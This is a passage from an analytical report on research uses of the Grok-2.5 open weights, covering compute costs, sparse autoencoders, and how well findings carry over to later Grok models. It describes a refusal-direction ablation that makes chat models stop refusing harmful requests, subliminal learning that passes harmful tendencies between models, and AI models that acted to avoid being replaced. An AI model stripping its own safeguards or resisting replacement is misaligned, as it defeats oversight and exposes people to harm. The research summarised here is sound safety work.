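| Training small additions by reinforcement learning | 1, but slow; 8 for a comfortable setup |
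| Retraining all weights by reinforcement learning | more than 8 |

The reinforcement learning method here is GRPO. The model generates several answers to the same question, a program scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Generating the answers takes much of the computing, so the comfortable setup uses four GPUs for that and four for training.

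The third row allows a check on an earlier estimate. At 12 bytes per weight, retraining all 30 billion weights should take 360 GB, which would fit on five H100s. Hugging Face recommends eight, because a real run also needs memory for intermediate results. Grok-2.5 is nine times as large, so at the same ratio it would need about 72 H100s, well above the theoretical minimum of 41.

OpenAI says that gpt-oss-120b can be fine-tuned on a single machine with H100s, and gpt-oss-20b, which runs in 16 GB of memory, on consumer hardware. At $3 per GPU-hour, a day with gpt-oss-120b on one GPU costs $72, an eighth of the price for Grok-2.5. The smaller model is also faster because it reads about 2.6 GB per token, compared with 57 GB for Grok-2.5. In ordinary computer memory, the test of 10,000 answers would take about 14 hours instead of two weeks, plus the time for any reasoning the model writes before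 each answer.

A large model need not be slow, as Muse Spark Open shows. Meta runs it on two Apple Mac Studio desktop computers with 512 GB of memory each. That leaves at most 10 bits for each of its 816 billion weights, so the copy must be compressed. At 8 bits per weight and the memory speed of 1.2 TB per second that Meta quotes, the computers could generate up to 29 tokens per second if they take turns. Grok-2.5 at 8 bits would fit on one of these computers but generate at most 10 tokens per second, because it uses nearly three times as many weights for each token.

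Software and hosting support differ just as much. Hugging Face announced that its transformers library, llama.cpp and vLLM could all run Muse Glimmer on release day, and it supplied working fine-tuning examples. Muse Spark Open launched with seven companies offering it through their APIs. No provider on Hugging Face offers Grok-2.5, and xAI's page there shows 92 requests for one.

### Sparse autoencoders

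One tool accounts for much of Gemma's popularity with people who study the internals of models. Researchers cannot interpret a token's list of numbers between layers one entry at a time, because a single entry may respond to French text, legal citations and the middle of long words. The usual explanation is that a model has to represent far more concepts than the list has entries, so it stores each concept as a direction spread over many entries and lets the directions overlap. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of this research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces the methods for separating these concepts to decades of work on sparse coding in other fields.

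A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites x as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large list:

f = act(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first step turns x into f, a much longer list with one entry for each feature, and act sets an entry to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. The second step tries to rebuild x from the features that remain. Each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one feature, and b_enc and b_dec are fixed offsets that the network also learns. Training minimises

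|x − x̂|² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in f)

The first term penalizes bad reconstructions, and the second penalizes using many features. With a larger λ, the autoencoder uses fewer features per token and reconstructs x less accurately. The autoencoder is trained without labels. Researchers afterwards interpret a feature by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly and describing what they have in common, a task they now often give to another language model.

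Suppose x has 2,304 entries, as in the 2-billion-weight version of Gemma 2, and the autoencoder has 16,384 features. For the word "Paris" in a travel article, perhaps 60 of the features are above zero, and their descriptions might include "cities in Europe", "France" and "tourism". A researcher can then set "France" to zero, rebuild x and let the model continue, to see whether the feature influences the text.

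Barez and colleagues list known faults in the method: features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change when researchers retrain the same autoencoder from a different random start. A large autoencoder may also split one concept into several narrower ones, so a researcher who finds a "deception" feature can't conclude that it covers every form of deception the model represents.

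A student can train one autoencoder on a small model, but training a full set is a large undertaking, which Google DeepMind has done for other researchers. Its first Gemma Scope release, in July 2024, contained more than 400 sparse autoencoders with over 30 million features in total. They covered every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-weight versions of Gemma 2 and some layers of the 27-billion-weight version. To train them, the company stored about 20 pebibytes of activations (the lists x for billions of tokens). Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025 for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion weights. It required about 110 petabytes of storage, and its autoencoders have over a trillion weights in total.

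Nobody appears to have made anything similar for Grok-2.5, but its size can be estimated from the model's dimensions. Grok-2.5 has 64 layers, and x has 8,192 entries. An autoencoder with 16 features per entry would have 131,072 features, so its two matrices would contain 2 × 8,192 × 131,072 weights, or 2.1 billion. One autoencoder per layer would bring the total to 137 billion weights, half as many as Grok-2.5 has. A set built the same way for the smallest Gemma 2 model would have 4.4 billion.

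Assume that the researchers train on four billion tokens and that an H100 sustains 300 trillion operations per second, about a third of its nominal speed.

- Running the text through Grok-2.5 takes two operations per active weight per token, which is about 4.4 days on eight H100s.
- Training the 64 autoencoders takes about three times two operations per weight per token, or 16 days on the same machine.
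- The two steps together cost about $12,000 at $3 per GPU-hour.

Google placed autoencoders at several points within each layer and trained versions with different values of λ, so that researchers could choose among them. Using three points per layer and five values of λ would raise the cost for Grok-2.5 to roughly $140,000. That is a lot for a university group, though a national institute or a company could pay it.

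Training all 64 autoencoders at once would take 2.2 TB of memory, or 28 more H100s. The group could train a few at a time instead, but it would have to either store the activations, which would take 4.2 petabytes at two bytes per number, or run the text through Grok-2.5 again for each batch of autoencoders, which would add several days each time. These figures leave out failed runs, staff and the work of describing 8.4 million features.

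xAI's licence seems to allow all of this. The larger obstacle is demand, since a shared set of autoencoders repays its cost only if many groups use it. Google had reason to expect that for a model that runs on a single GPU.

### Two experiments, and whether Grok-2.5 could have hosted them

Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) developed PISCES to remove a topic from a model's knowledge without damaging the rest. The method, which Barez and colleagues describe in detail, needs sparse autoencoders from its first step, collecting the features whose descriptions match the unwanted topic, such as biological toxins. It then decomposes each column of W_down, one per neuron, into features. Where a column contains an unwanted feature, PISCES gives that feature a negative weight and writes the altered column back into the model. The change is permanent, so the model no longer needs a filter for that topic.

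The group tested PISCES on Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. Accuracy on questions about the erased topic fell to as low as 7.7%. Compared with competing methods, the edits were up to 31% more specific, meaning they did less damage to related knowledge, and up to 38% more robust to attempts to reteach the topic.

Running this experiment on Grok-2.5 would first require training autoencoders for it. The rest of the procedure would scale easily. Grok-2.5 has 163,840 neurons per layer, counting all eight experts and the always-active block, or about 10.5 million in total. That is 44 times as many as the smallest Gemma 2, but each column needs only one pass through an autoencoder. The group would also have to test the edited model on eight GPUs for every topic and setting it tried. The experiment was possible on Gemma because Google had already paid to train the autoencoders, which was the expensive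 part, but it would have been impractical on Grok-2.5.

Arditi and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), needed much less. They ran a few hundred harmful and harmless instructions through a chat model, averaged x separately for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. After scaling the result to length one, they had a direction r. They then removed r from x at every layer as the model worked:

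x′ = x − (r · x) r

This removes only the part of x that points along r. The models then mostly stopped refusing harmful requests, while adding r instead made them refuse harmless ones. The method worked on all 13 chat models tested, which ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights and included two Gemma models.

This experiment would need almost no changes to work on Grok-2.5. It requires no retraining or autoencoders, and a few hundred short prompts take very little computing, so it might take an afternoon on a rented machine with eight GPUs and cost $100 to $200. Most published code for this work assumes Hugging Face's transformers library, so the group would probably have to write its own code to record and change x in SGLang. It would also have to decide whether xAI's Acceptable Use Policy applies to removing refusals from a private copy. The result would be useful because Grok-2.5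 is larger than any of the 13 models and xAI marketed Grok as more willing to answer than its rivals. If one direction controlled its refusals too, that would be evidence that the mechanism does not depend on a developer's attitude to refusing.

Grok-2.5 suits experiments that read or adjust the model directly. These need less preparation, and the model's size adds hours to the work. Small siblings are clearly better for methods that need more preparation because they depend on a shared tool or on hundreds of training runs.

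### How many people use them

Hugging Face shows a download count for each model. The counts below come from different dates in 2026.

| Model | Date | Downloads | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2.5 | early September | 9,066 | one month |
| gpt-oss-120b | 19 March | 4,624,125 | one month |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8 July | 4.3 million | 30 days |
| gpt-oss-20b | 29 May | 8.1 million | labelled all-time, probably one month |
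| Muse Glimmer | 23 August | 521,000 | at most the 13 days since release |

The March figure comes from a copy of the page by OpenAI (2025), the July figure from DEV.co's *gpt oss 120b*, and the Glimmer figure from Meta's *Muse Glimmer* collection on Hugging Face. Tech for Dev's *openai gpt oss 20b* labels its 8.1 million as an all-time total. That seems unlikely, because the smaller, cheaper model would then average about 800,000 downloads a month while the larger one had over four million. Hugging Face's API reports the last 30 days by default, so the site probably mislabelled a monthly count. I found no dated count for a Gemma model to compare with these.

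Hugging Face recorded about 500 times as many downloads of gpt-oss-120b as of Grok-2.5, a gap too wide for the different dates to explain. It counts requests for particular files, usually the short configuration file, so a program that reads only Grok-2.5's settings adds one to the total. If all 9,066 of Grok-2.5's recorded downloads had been complete, Hugging Face would have sent out 4.9 petabytes. A single company can also add thousands to a model's count if its servers fetch the model again at every restart. This probably inflates the gpt-oss count more, since businesses run it in products.

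The download counts also miss other kinds of use. OpenAI's page has instructions for getting gpt-oss through Ollama and LM Studio, two programs for running models on personal computers, and Ollama keeps its own copies. People who use a hosted version download nothing. Compressed copies have their own pages with separate counts, which matters for Grok-2.5 because most people could only run it compressed.

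Derived models are a better sign of effort than downloads, because somebody had to make and upload each derived model. After a year, Grok-2.5 had seven fine-tuned versions, one merge (a blend of its weights with another model's) and ten compressed copies. Seven small demo programs on Hugging Face used it, compared with 100 for gpt-oss-120b, which may be the most that the page displays. Neither downloads nor derived models measure research. A paper explaining how Grok-2.5 refuses requests would need only one download and might produce no derived model, and a popular email-writing assistant could be downloaded millions of times without producing any findings.

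### Flagships that developers release while they are current

Size used to be the strongest argument for studying a former flagship, because some behaviour might appear only in large models. But several developers now publish the weights of their largest models at launch, so researchers who want to study a large model don't have to wait for a developer to retire a closed one.

Three companies had already released models with more total weights when xAI released Grok-2.5 in August 2025. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and its largest version has 405 billion weights, all active for every token. Two Chinese companies followed. DeepSeek released V3 that December, with 671 billion weights and 37 billion active, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025, with about a trillion weights and 32 billion active. Grok-2.5 has 115 billion active weights, more than either Chinese model but less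 than a third as many as Llama 3.1. It therefore never offered outsiders a scale they couldn't already get elsewhere. Grok-1 did for a while, since it was among the largest models anyone could download in March 2024.

DeepSeek and Moonshot have continued this practice with DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. Researchers studying how very large models behave in general can use the newest of these and avoid Grok-2.5's main weaknesses as research material, which are its age, lack of reasoning training and missing documentation. DeepSeek published a technical report on V3 along with the base and post-trained models, and Meta also published both versions of Llama 3.1. Researchers can therefore compare these models before and after post-training, which neither Grok release allows.

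Openly released flagships such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 still cost more to study than small siblings. At 8 bits per weight, DeepSeek V3 takes up 671 GB, two and a half times as much as Grok-2.5, and Kimi K2 would need about a terabyte. Researchers can study the answers of such models cheaply through hosting companies that charge by the token, but to record the internals they have to load all the weights themselves. They need a former flagship, rather than another open model, only to study how its own developer's product worked.

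## How much does a former flagship reveal about its successors?

A former flagship can stand in for the current closed model only if the two are similar, and for most companies, outsiders can't check whether they are. Raschka calls Grok 2.5 "a rare look at a real production system", though he adds that the system is last year's. xAI has released two models from the same line, so outsiders can compare them. The Grok-2.5 files show how accurately someone could have predicted xAI's later models from the Grok-1 files in March 2024.

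### What Grok-1 would have predicted about Grok-2.5

The table shows where the simplest forecast, that nothing changes from Grok-1 to Grok-2.5, would have been right. The Grok-1 column follows xAI's README and code, because conversions by outside developers can differ. For example, one on Hugging Face has a default text limit of 4,096 tokens, half the real figure. The Grok-2.5 column follows a copy of its configuration file on Hugging Face, and the totals were calculated earlier from these dimensions.

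| Feature | Grok-1 | Grok-2.5 | Was "no change" right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 64 | 64 | yes |
| Experts per layer (used per token) | 8 (2) | 8 (2) | yes |
| Vocabulary | 131,072 | 131,072 | yes |
| Key and value heads | 8 | 8 | yes |
| Width of each head | 128 | 128 | yes |
| Normalisations per layer | 4 | 4 | yes |
| Ceiling on attention scores | 30 | 30 | yes |
| Width | 6,144 | 8,192 | no |
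| Query heads | 48 | 64 | no |
| Inner width of an expert | 32,768 | 16,384 | no |
| Always-active block | none | one per layer | no |
| Token tables | one, shared | two, separate | no |
| Maximum text length in tokens | 8,192 | 131,072 | no |
| Total weights | 315.7 billion | 269.5 billion | no, lower |
| Active weights | 83.8 billion | 114.9 billion | no, higher |

The forecast is right about the general layout and wrong about most of the sizes. Its score of seven rows out of fifteen is not meaningful because the rows are not independent. For example, the number of query heads follows from the width of the model and the width of each head. The errors would still have mattered in practice. A laboratory that planned for a model identical to Grok-1 would have overestimated the memory Grok-2.5 needs by 17% and underestimated the computation per token by 27%.

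Some of the correct rows are better evidence of continuity than others. Mixtral also uses two of eight experts and has heads of width 128, so a reader could have guessed both without Grok-1. Four normalisations per layer and a ceiling of exactly 30 on attention scores are less common. Together with the multipliers, whose formulas fit both models, they suggest that xAI's engineers kept the same design and adjusted it. The designs are close enough that vLLM runs both models from one file of code. It handles a model as Grok-2 if the configuration turns on the always-active block or lists a separate inner width for the experts, and otherwise as Grok-1.

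Readers could have corrected one of the wrong rows from xAI's blog, without any model weights. Less than two weeks after releasing Grok-1, xAI announced that Grok-1.5 could handle 128,000 tokens, 16 times as many as before. The Grok-2.5 configuration extends the original limit of 8,192 tokens by the same factor.

Even people who had the Grok-2.5 files sometimes got its size wrong. When the Hugging Face user amgadhasan asked *What do we know about the architecture so far?*, one person replied that the configuration file described the same architecture as Grok-1, and so a model with 314 billion weights. The mistake was easy to make because the file lists the architecture as "Grok1ForCausalLM" and includes the figure 32,768, the inner width of Grok-1's experts. Another person assumed that xAI had followed the rest of the industry and guessed about 260 billion weights with 30 billion active,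 a share typical of newer designs such as DeepSeek's. Others in the discussion calculated the size from the matrices and got about 270 billion weights, with 115 billion active.

How far the result extends to Grok 3 and Grok 4 is a matter of judgment, because it rests on a single comparison. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating probabilities from very few trials, a feature that has survived one change has a 2/(n + 2) probability of surviving the next n changes. A feature that Grok-1 and Grok-2.5 share would then have a two-thirds chance of being in Grok 3 and an even chance of being in Grok 4. These estimates ignore any other information about the later models, and what xAI has said about those models lowers the odds.

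### What xAI says about Grok 3 and later models

xAI's launch posts for Grok 3 and Grok 4 do not give the number of layers, experts or weights. They mostly describe computing power and test scores.

The best-known claim about Grok 3 is a tenfold increase in computing power, but the baseline varies by source. xAI compares it with "previous state-of-the-art models" without naming them, while Tweakers names Grok 2. According to the Irish Examiner's *Elon Musk claims new Grok-3 model outperforms OpenAI and Google rivals*, Musk said Grok 3 has "more than 10 times" the computing power of its predecessor. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk's xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025) reports 10 to 15 times that of Grok-2.

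The Grok-2.5 files make a rough check possible, at least of whether xAI had the hardware. Pretraining takes about six operations per active weight per token. Suppose xAI trained Grok-2.5 on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the amount Meta reported for Llama 3.1. The calculation is

6 × 114.9 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ operations

Ten times that is 10²⁶ operations. SiliconANGLE says xAI launched its Colossus computing cluster in September 2024 with 100,000 H100s, and Musk said that Grok 3 finished pretraining in early January, around four months later. At the 300 trillion operations per second assumed earlier for an H100, the cluster would need about 40 days for a tenfold increase and 60 for a fifteenfold one. The claim is therefore possible, but this check cannot confirm it because the real amount of text is unknown.

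A tenfold increase in training compute would also reveal little about Grok 3's design. xAI could have used it to train a model identical in design to Grok-2.5 on ten times as much text, or a model with ten times as many active weights on the same amount of text. If it had scaled both equally, each would have grown by a factor of about 3.2, and Grok 3 would have had 363 billion active weights.

xAI's statement that Grok 3 handles 1 million tokens, eight times as many as its previous models, does match the released files, since eight times the Grok-2.5 limit of 131,072 is 1,048,576. But Grok 4's limit is 256,000 tokens through the API, so an estimate extrapolated from the first three models would have been far too high.

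Outsiders can test claims about a model's quality more easily than claims about its training. The Irish Examiner noted at launch that nobody had independently verified Grok 3's performance. An early version had already reached first place in Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between anonymous answers. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who has since left the company, tried the model and judged it close to OpenAI's strongest, though he also found that it made up facts. These results don't show how xAI built the model.

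xAI says that it used its cluster of 200,000 GPUs to train Grok 4 with reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" and made training six times more efficient. Earlier reinforcement learning had relied mostly on mathematics and programming tasks whose answers a program can verify, and xAI says it added many more domains.

The figures for the size of this effort are hard to reconcile. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports xAI's claim that Grok 4 used ten times as much computing power for reinforcement learning as Grok 3. R&D World quotes Musk as saying that Grok 4 had "100 times more training than Grok 2". On a scale where Grok-2's total is 1, Grok 3's is 10. If Grok 4's pretraining used about as much computing power as Grok 3's, and its reinforcement learning used the same amount again, its total is 20. To reach 100, reinforcement learning would have needed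 nine times as much as pretraining, which is hard to reconcile with "at pretraining scale". Musk may have multiplied a tenfold increase in pretraining by a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, although these are separate quantities.

By either figure, most of what distinguishes Grok 4 from Grok-2.5 comes from a kind of training that Grok-2.5 had little, if any, of.

*Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists Grok 4 at 1.7 trillion weights but its architectural details as undisclosed. In June 2026, Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* reported xAI's statement that a new model, Grok V9-Medium, had finished training with 1.5 trillion weights, about three times as many as the model then in production. The production model would therefore have had about 500 billion, less than a third of the figure for Grok 4. xAI may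 have switched to a smaller model that was cheaper to run, or the 1.7 trillion figure may be wrong.

A model's total size doesn't determine how much compute it needs per token. A model with 1.5 trillion weights would use 639 billion of them for each token if it activated the same share as Grok-2.5, and 83 billion if it activated the same share as DeepSeek V3.

In May 2026 Musk announced that SpaceX had nearly finished a training system written in C, according to IBTimes Australia's *SpaceX Develops Custom AI Training Stack in C for Massive Compute Cluster*. He said that it could run more than ten times as fast as JAX on 220,000 of Nvidia's newer GPUs, and that Grok 5 would use it. In November, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* reported that he said C and C++ software had replaced JAX and SGLang in reinforcement learning and in running the models.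 xAI had released Grok-1 with JAX code and recommended SGLang for Grok-2.5, so by this account it no longer used either program for those tasks.

New software changes which model designs are practical to build and run, although the same weights give nearly the same answers in any correct program. xAI split the Grok-2.5 files for eight GPUs that share the work on every matrix. The new training system relies heavily on pipeline parallelism, in which different GPUs hold different layers and pass the results for each token from one to the next. A design that suited the old arrangement may have no advantage in the new one, so xAI has less reason to keep it.

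| Claim | Who made it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 used 10 to 15 times Grok-2's computing power | xAI | None, though xAI had enough hardware |
| Grok 3 handles eight times as much text as earlier models | xAI | The earlier limit matches the Grok-2.5 files |
| Grok 3 is among the strongest models | xAI | Partial, from user votes and hands-on tests |
| Grok 4 used ten times Grok 3's reinforcement learning | xAI | None |
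| Grok 4 has 1.7 trillion weights | Press | None, and a later xAI figure makes it doubtful |
| Grok V9-Medium has 1.5 trillion weights | xAI | None |
| C and C++ software replaced JAX and SGLang | Musk | None |

### Grok-1 code in X's recommendation algorithm

There is some direct evidence that Musk's companies still used Grok-1's design long after the chatbot had switched to newer models. On 20 January 2026, X published the code that chooses posts for its users' "For You" feed. Asianet Newsable quoted X's engineering team as saying that the "same transformer architecture as xAI's Grok model" powered the algorithm.

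Phoenix, the component that ranks posts, uses a record of a user's likes, replies and reposts to estimate the probability of each kind of reaction to each candidate post. Candidates can attend to the user's history but not to one another, so a post's score does not depend on which others are in the same batch. X (2026) says in the README that it ported the transformer from the Grok-1 open release and changed the inputs and the attention rules. It describes the result as "representative of the model used internally", apart from optimisations for scale.

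In an update on 15 May, X (2026) added a small trained version of Phoenix, with two layers and a width of 256, in an archive of about 3 GB. Grok-style layers can make up very little of that archive, because even with eight experts each, in Grok-1's proportions, the two layers would have about 17 million weights, or 70 MB at four bytes per weight. The rest is probably mostly tables for looking up users, authors and posts.

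This shows that a design from 2023 was still good enough for one of X's main products in 2026, but it is weak evidence about the chat models. Phoenix has no vocabulary of words and learned from reactions to posts, so it uses the same form of calculation as Grok-1 but has none of its language. X also had a practical reason to build its published example on Grok-1, because that code was already public under a permissive licence. The announcement cannot be literally true of every Grok, since the always-active block shows that xAI had changed the chat model's architecture by 2024.

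### Does behaviour pass from one model to the next?

Comparing Grok-1 with Grok-2.5 cannot show how much a former flagship reveals about its successors, because xAI released only the base model of Grok-1, which has no assistant behaviour for Grok-2.5 to inherit. The evidence has to come from other tests.

Behaviour can change quickly from one model to the next. Deniz and colleagues measured safety scores for three closed Groks and found that the score for handling harmful requests fell by nine points from Grok 4 to Grok 4.1. A researcher who used Grok 4 as a guide to its successor would have missed that drop. Privacy scores barely changed across the three models, so some behaviour may well be stable, but nobody could have known in advance which score would stay the same.

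A model can also inherit behaviour more directly, by training on text that an older model wrote, as developers often have it do. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained something other than numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal in 12% of answers before this training and in more than 60% afterwards. Numbers written by a model that the group had trained to misbehave passed on harmful tendencies in the same way.

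The preference generally did not transfer when the new model was built on a different base model, such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5. It did transfer between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started training from the same weights, so a closely matched base model can be enough.

A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Let θ₀ be the weights that both models start from, and suppose that the older model (the teacher) acquired its trait through a small change d, so that its weights are θ₀ + d. For any input, its output then differs from the original output by about J d, where J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. The new model (the student) still has the weights θ₀, so J d is exactly the gap that training tries to close. One small training step changes the student's weights by

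s = η Jᵀ J d

where η is the size of the step and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply the two changes entry by entry and add up the results:

s · d = η |J d|²

This can never be negative, so whatever the text is about, even if it is only numbers, the step does not move the student away from the teacher's trait and usually moves it closer. If the student starts from unrelated weights, the gap between the two outputs mostly reflects other differences between the models, and the argument no longer applies.

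### What a fresh start implies for Grok

xAI appears to have pretrained each of its main models afresh. Grok-2.5 cannot simply continue Grok-1, because its matrices have different shapes. Musk said that Grok 3 had its own pretraining run, which ended in January 2025, and he said the same of Grok 4.8 in November 2026. Developers do have ways to enlarge a trained model and carry on from there, but xAI has not mentioned using one.

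If that is right, a hidden trait in Grok-2.5 would probably not reach Grok 3 through text that shows no sign of it, but a trait visible in the text still could. If xAI trained Grok 3 on Grok-2.5 answers that contained a certain kind of joke, Grok 3 would learn the joke whatever weights it started from. Grok's replies on X are also public posts, so they could end up in later training data even if nobody at xAI selected them. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this happened, since xAI does not disclose its data.

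Findings about a model's weights also generally carry over directly only if the successor was built from that model. Mixtral's experts resemble the feed-forward block in Mistral 7B, probably because Mistral built one model from the other. Separately trained models usually show no such resemblance, even when their weights have the same shapes. A neuron that responds to legal text in Grok-2.5 would have no counterpart at the same position in a model that started from different random numbers. Grok 3 may well have neurons or directions that do the same job, but researchers would have to find them again.

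xAI may have built Grok 4 from Grok 3's pretrained weights. It has not said so, but its post presents the new work on Grok 4 mainly as reinforcement learning. If the two models do share a base, Grok 3 would be a far better proxy for Grok 4 than Grok-2.5 is for either, and comparing Grok 3's answers with Grok 4's could show roughly what the extra reinforcement learning changed.

### Which findings carry over

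Findings about xAI's engineering are the safest to apply to later models, though they become less reliable with each generation. Anyone writing software for a future Grok release would do well to prepare for four normalisations per layer and multipliers that follow the known formulas, and to keep the number of experts adjustable. Research methods carry over better than any single result. For example, a program that finds the direction behind Grok-2.5's refusals should need few changes to work on Grok 3, if xAI publishes that model.

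General mechanisms plausibly carry over too, but mostly because they appear in models from many developers. If Grok-2.5 had a refusal direction, Grok 3 probably would too, but most of the evidence for that would be the 13 other models in which Arditi and colleagues found one. Finding no refusal direction in Grok-2.5 would be more informative because it would suggest something particular to xAI, though the cause might be one training run rather than a habit of the company.

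Specific numbers and locations in Grok-2.5 do not carry over to later models: the probability that it agrees with a political statement, its refusal rate, the function of a given expert, or the coordinates of any direction in its weights. The cause of a behaviour may persist, however. If Grok-2.5 leans a certain way because xAI instructs its raters to reward that leaning, later models will probably lean the same way as long as the instructions don't change.

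Researchers can test whether some findings about an open model hold for its closed successor by using them to predict the successor's answers. For example, they could scan Grok-2.5's token table for badly trained tokens, which the model cannot repeat, then use a few hundred API requests to check whether Grok 3 stumbles over the same strings more often than over other rare words. If it does, xAI probably kept the vocabulary and trained on a similar mix of text. If it does not, xAI may have changed the vocabulary or just trained those tokens better. Researchers can test findings about political questions and requests for advice in the same way. Even when a prediction succeeds, the two models may behave alike for different reasons.

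Outsiders cannot use Grok-2.5 to settle questions about the internals of newer Grok models. They cannot learn from it whether Grok 4's written reasoning reflects how that model reaches an answer, because Grok-2.5 never went through Grok 4's reasoning training. They also cannot learn whether a refusal by Grok 4 comes from its weights or from a filter in front of them. For these questions, a small open model such as gpt-oss, which reasons at length, is closer to Grok 4 in training than Grok-2.5 is, even though another company built it.

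## Why do developers release some former flagships and keep others closed?

If researchers had the weights of Grok 3, they could check directly how much of what they learn from Grok-2.5 also applies to the newer model. Musk has said more than once that the Grok 3 weights will be released, but they had not been by the start of December 2026.

### The Grok 3 promise

xAI announced a general rule when it launched Grok 3 in February 2025. The Irish Examiner reported that the company planned to open earlier versions of Grok once the latest one was fully mature, and that Musk expected Grok 3 to reach that point in a few months. The rule doesn't say how to recognise a mature model, so outsiders could not work out when a release was due.

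When Musk announced the open release of Grok-2.5 in August 2025, he said that Grok 3 would follow in about six months, or around 23 February 2026. That was in line with xAI's record, since it had openly released Grok-2.5 about six months after Grok 3 replaced it. The same interval after the launch of Grok 4 would have ended in the second week of January 2026.

On 8 February 2026, an X user asked Musk whether xAI would make Grok 3 openly available, and he answered "Yes". TechBriefly reported that this confirmation "fulfills" the August pledge, but Musk had not released the model or named a new date, and the pledge's six-month deadline passed two weeks later.

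The subject came up again that spring, when Musk testified in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its founding mission. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked whether xAI had made its advanced versions of Grok open source. "No, but it will," Musk said, according to techyes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, a running account of the trial. The Mendocino Voice also reported his testimony that xAI had not opened its most current models. Musk was speaking of advanced versions of Grok in general and did not commit to releasing Grok 3 or to a date.

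Daily News' *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3* reports that Reddit users were discussing the missed deadline by July. It is only a short summary of a forum thread, but nothing since contradicts it. Around the start of December 2026, Grok-1 and Grok-2.5 were still the only Grok language models with published weights.

| Model | What Musk promised | What happened |
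|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | 11 March 2024: within a week | Published six days later |
| Grok-2.5 | February 2025: in a few months, once Grok 3 was mature | Published about six months later |
| Grok 3 | 23 August 2025: in about six months | Not published by 1 December 2026, 281 days after the deadline |

By that date, Grok 3 had been out for more than 21 months, whereas xAI released Grok-2's weights about a year after launching the model. The company had also moved on to newer models. In November, IBTimes UK reported that Musk expected Grok 5 to surpass a leading rival within two or three months.

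xAI may wait until a model is two generations old before releasing it, which would explain the delay. Its release of Grok-2.5 came 45 days after Grok 4 launched. On the same schedule, Grok 3 would be released some weeks after Grok 5, probably in early 2027. But this explanation rests on a single precedent and doesn't fit Musk's six-month estimate, which he gave without mentioning Grok 5.

### What other developers do with old models

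OpenAI set the best-known early precedent for holding weights back. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a version with 124 million because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading or abusive text. It released versions with 355 million weights in May and 774 million in August, and the full model on 5 November.

OpenAI and its outside partners ran tests between the stages of GPT-2's release. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, readers gave the text of the three larger versions credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. The full model was barely more convincing than the one already public, and OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had also published their own copy of the full-size model in August, after spending about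 $50,000 on computing. GPT-2 was a research model without paying customers, so it was never a former flagship in the sense used here, but it shows what a developer can learn by releasing in steps.

OpenAI has kept its later flagships closed even after retiring them. When it removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT at the end of April 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would keep the weights on a special hard drive to give to historians one day.

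OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but brought it back for paying users within days because so many complained. Some had grown attached to the model's warm manner. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Users campaigned under the slogan "keep4o", and some asked OpenAI to publish the weights if it no longer wanted to run the model, which OpenAI has not done.

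In November 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, but it did not offer to publish them. It gave several reasons for preserving them: some users value a particular model, researchers lose the chance to study old ones, some models in its tests had acted to avoid being replaced, and models might have preferences that matter morally. It has since kept one retired model, Claude Opus 3, available to paying users.

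A company that preserves a model's weights privately can still publish them later, but it can't take them back once they are published. Outside researchers, though, have no more access to a preserved model that nobody serves than to a deleted one.

Few other companies have opened a true former flagship:

- **Baidu.** The Chinese search company launched ERNIE 4.5 on 16 March 2025 and published a family of ten ERNIE 4.5 models on 30 June, 106 days later. It had announced the open release in February, before the launch, and its next generation, ERNIE 5.0, came only in November. A faster "Turbo" version had appeared in April, so ERNIE 4.5 was partly superseded, but this was closer to a planned open release of a current family.
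- **Mistral.** The French company published Mistral Large 2 on the day it launched, in July 2024, and did the same with Mistral Large 3 in December 2025. It has not published the first Mistral Large, which those models replaced. So it opens current flagships and has left an old one closed, the reverse of xAI's practice.
- **Meta.** Muse Spark 1.2 is the clearest case besides Grok-2.5. On 10 August 2026 Meta said it would open the weights "in the coming weeks", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Can Meta's New AI Model Muse Glimmer Beat Chinese Rivals?* (2026), and it did so 66 days later.

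### The case for publishing

Musk's February 2025 rule assumes that a model loses most of its commercial value once a better one has replaced it. xAI's prices support that assumption. The company launched Grok 3 for business customers in April 2025 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, while Grok 4.5, released in July 2026, started at $2 and $6. Customers who have built and tested their software around Grok 3 may still prefer it, but they would be a small market, and xAI's licence could limit commercial use by others.

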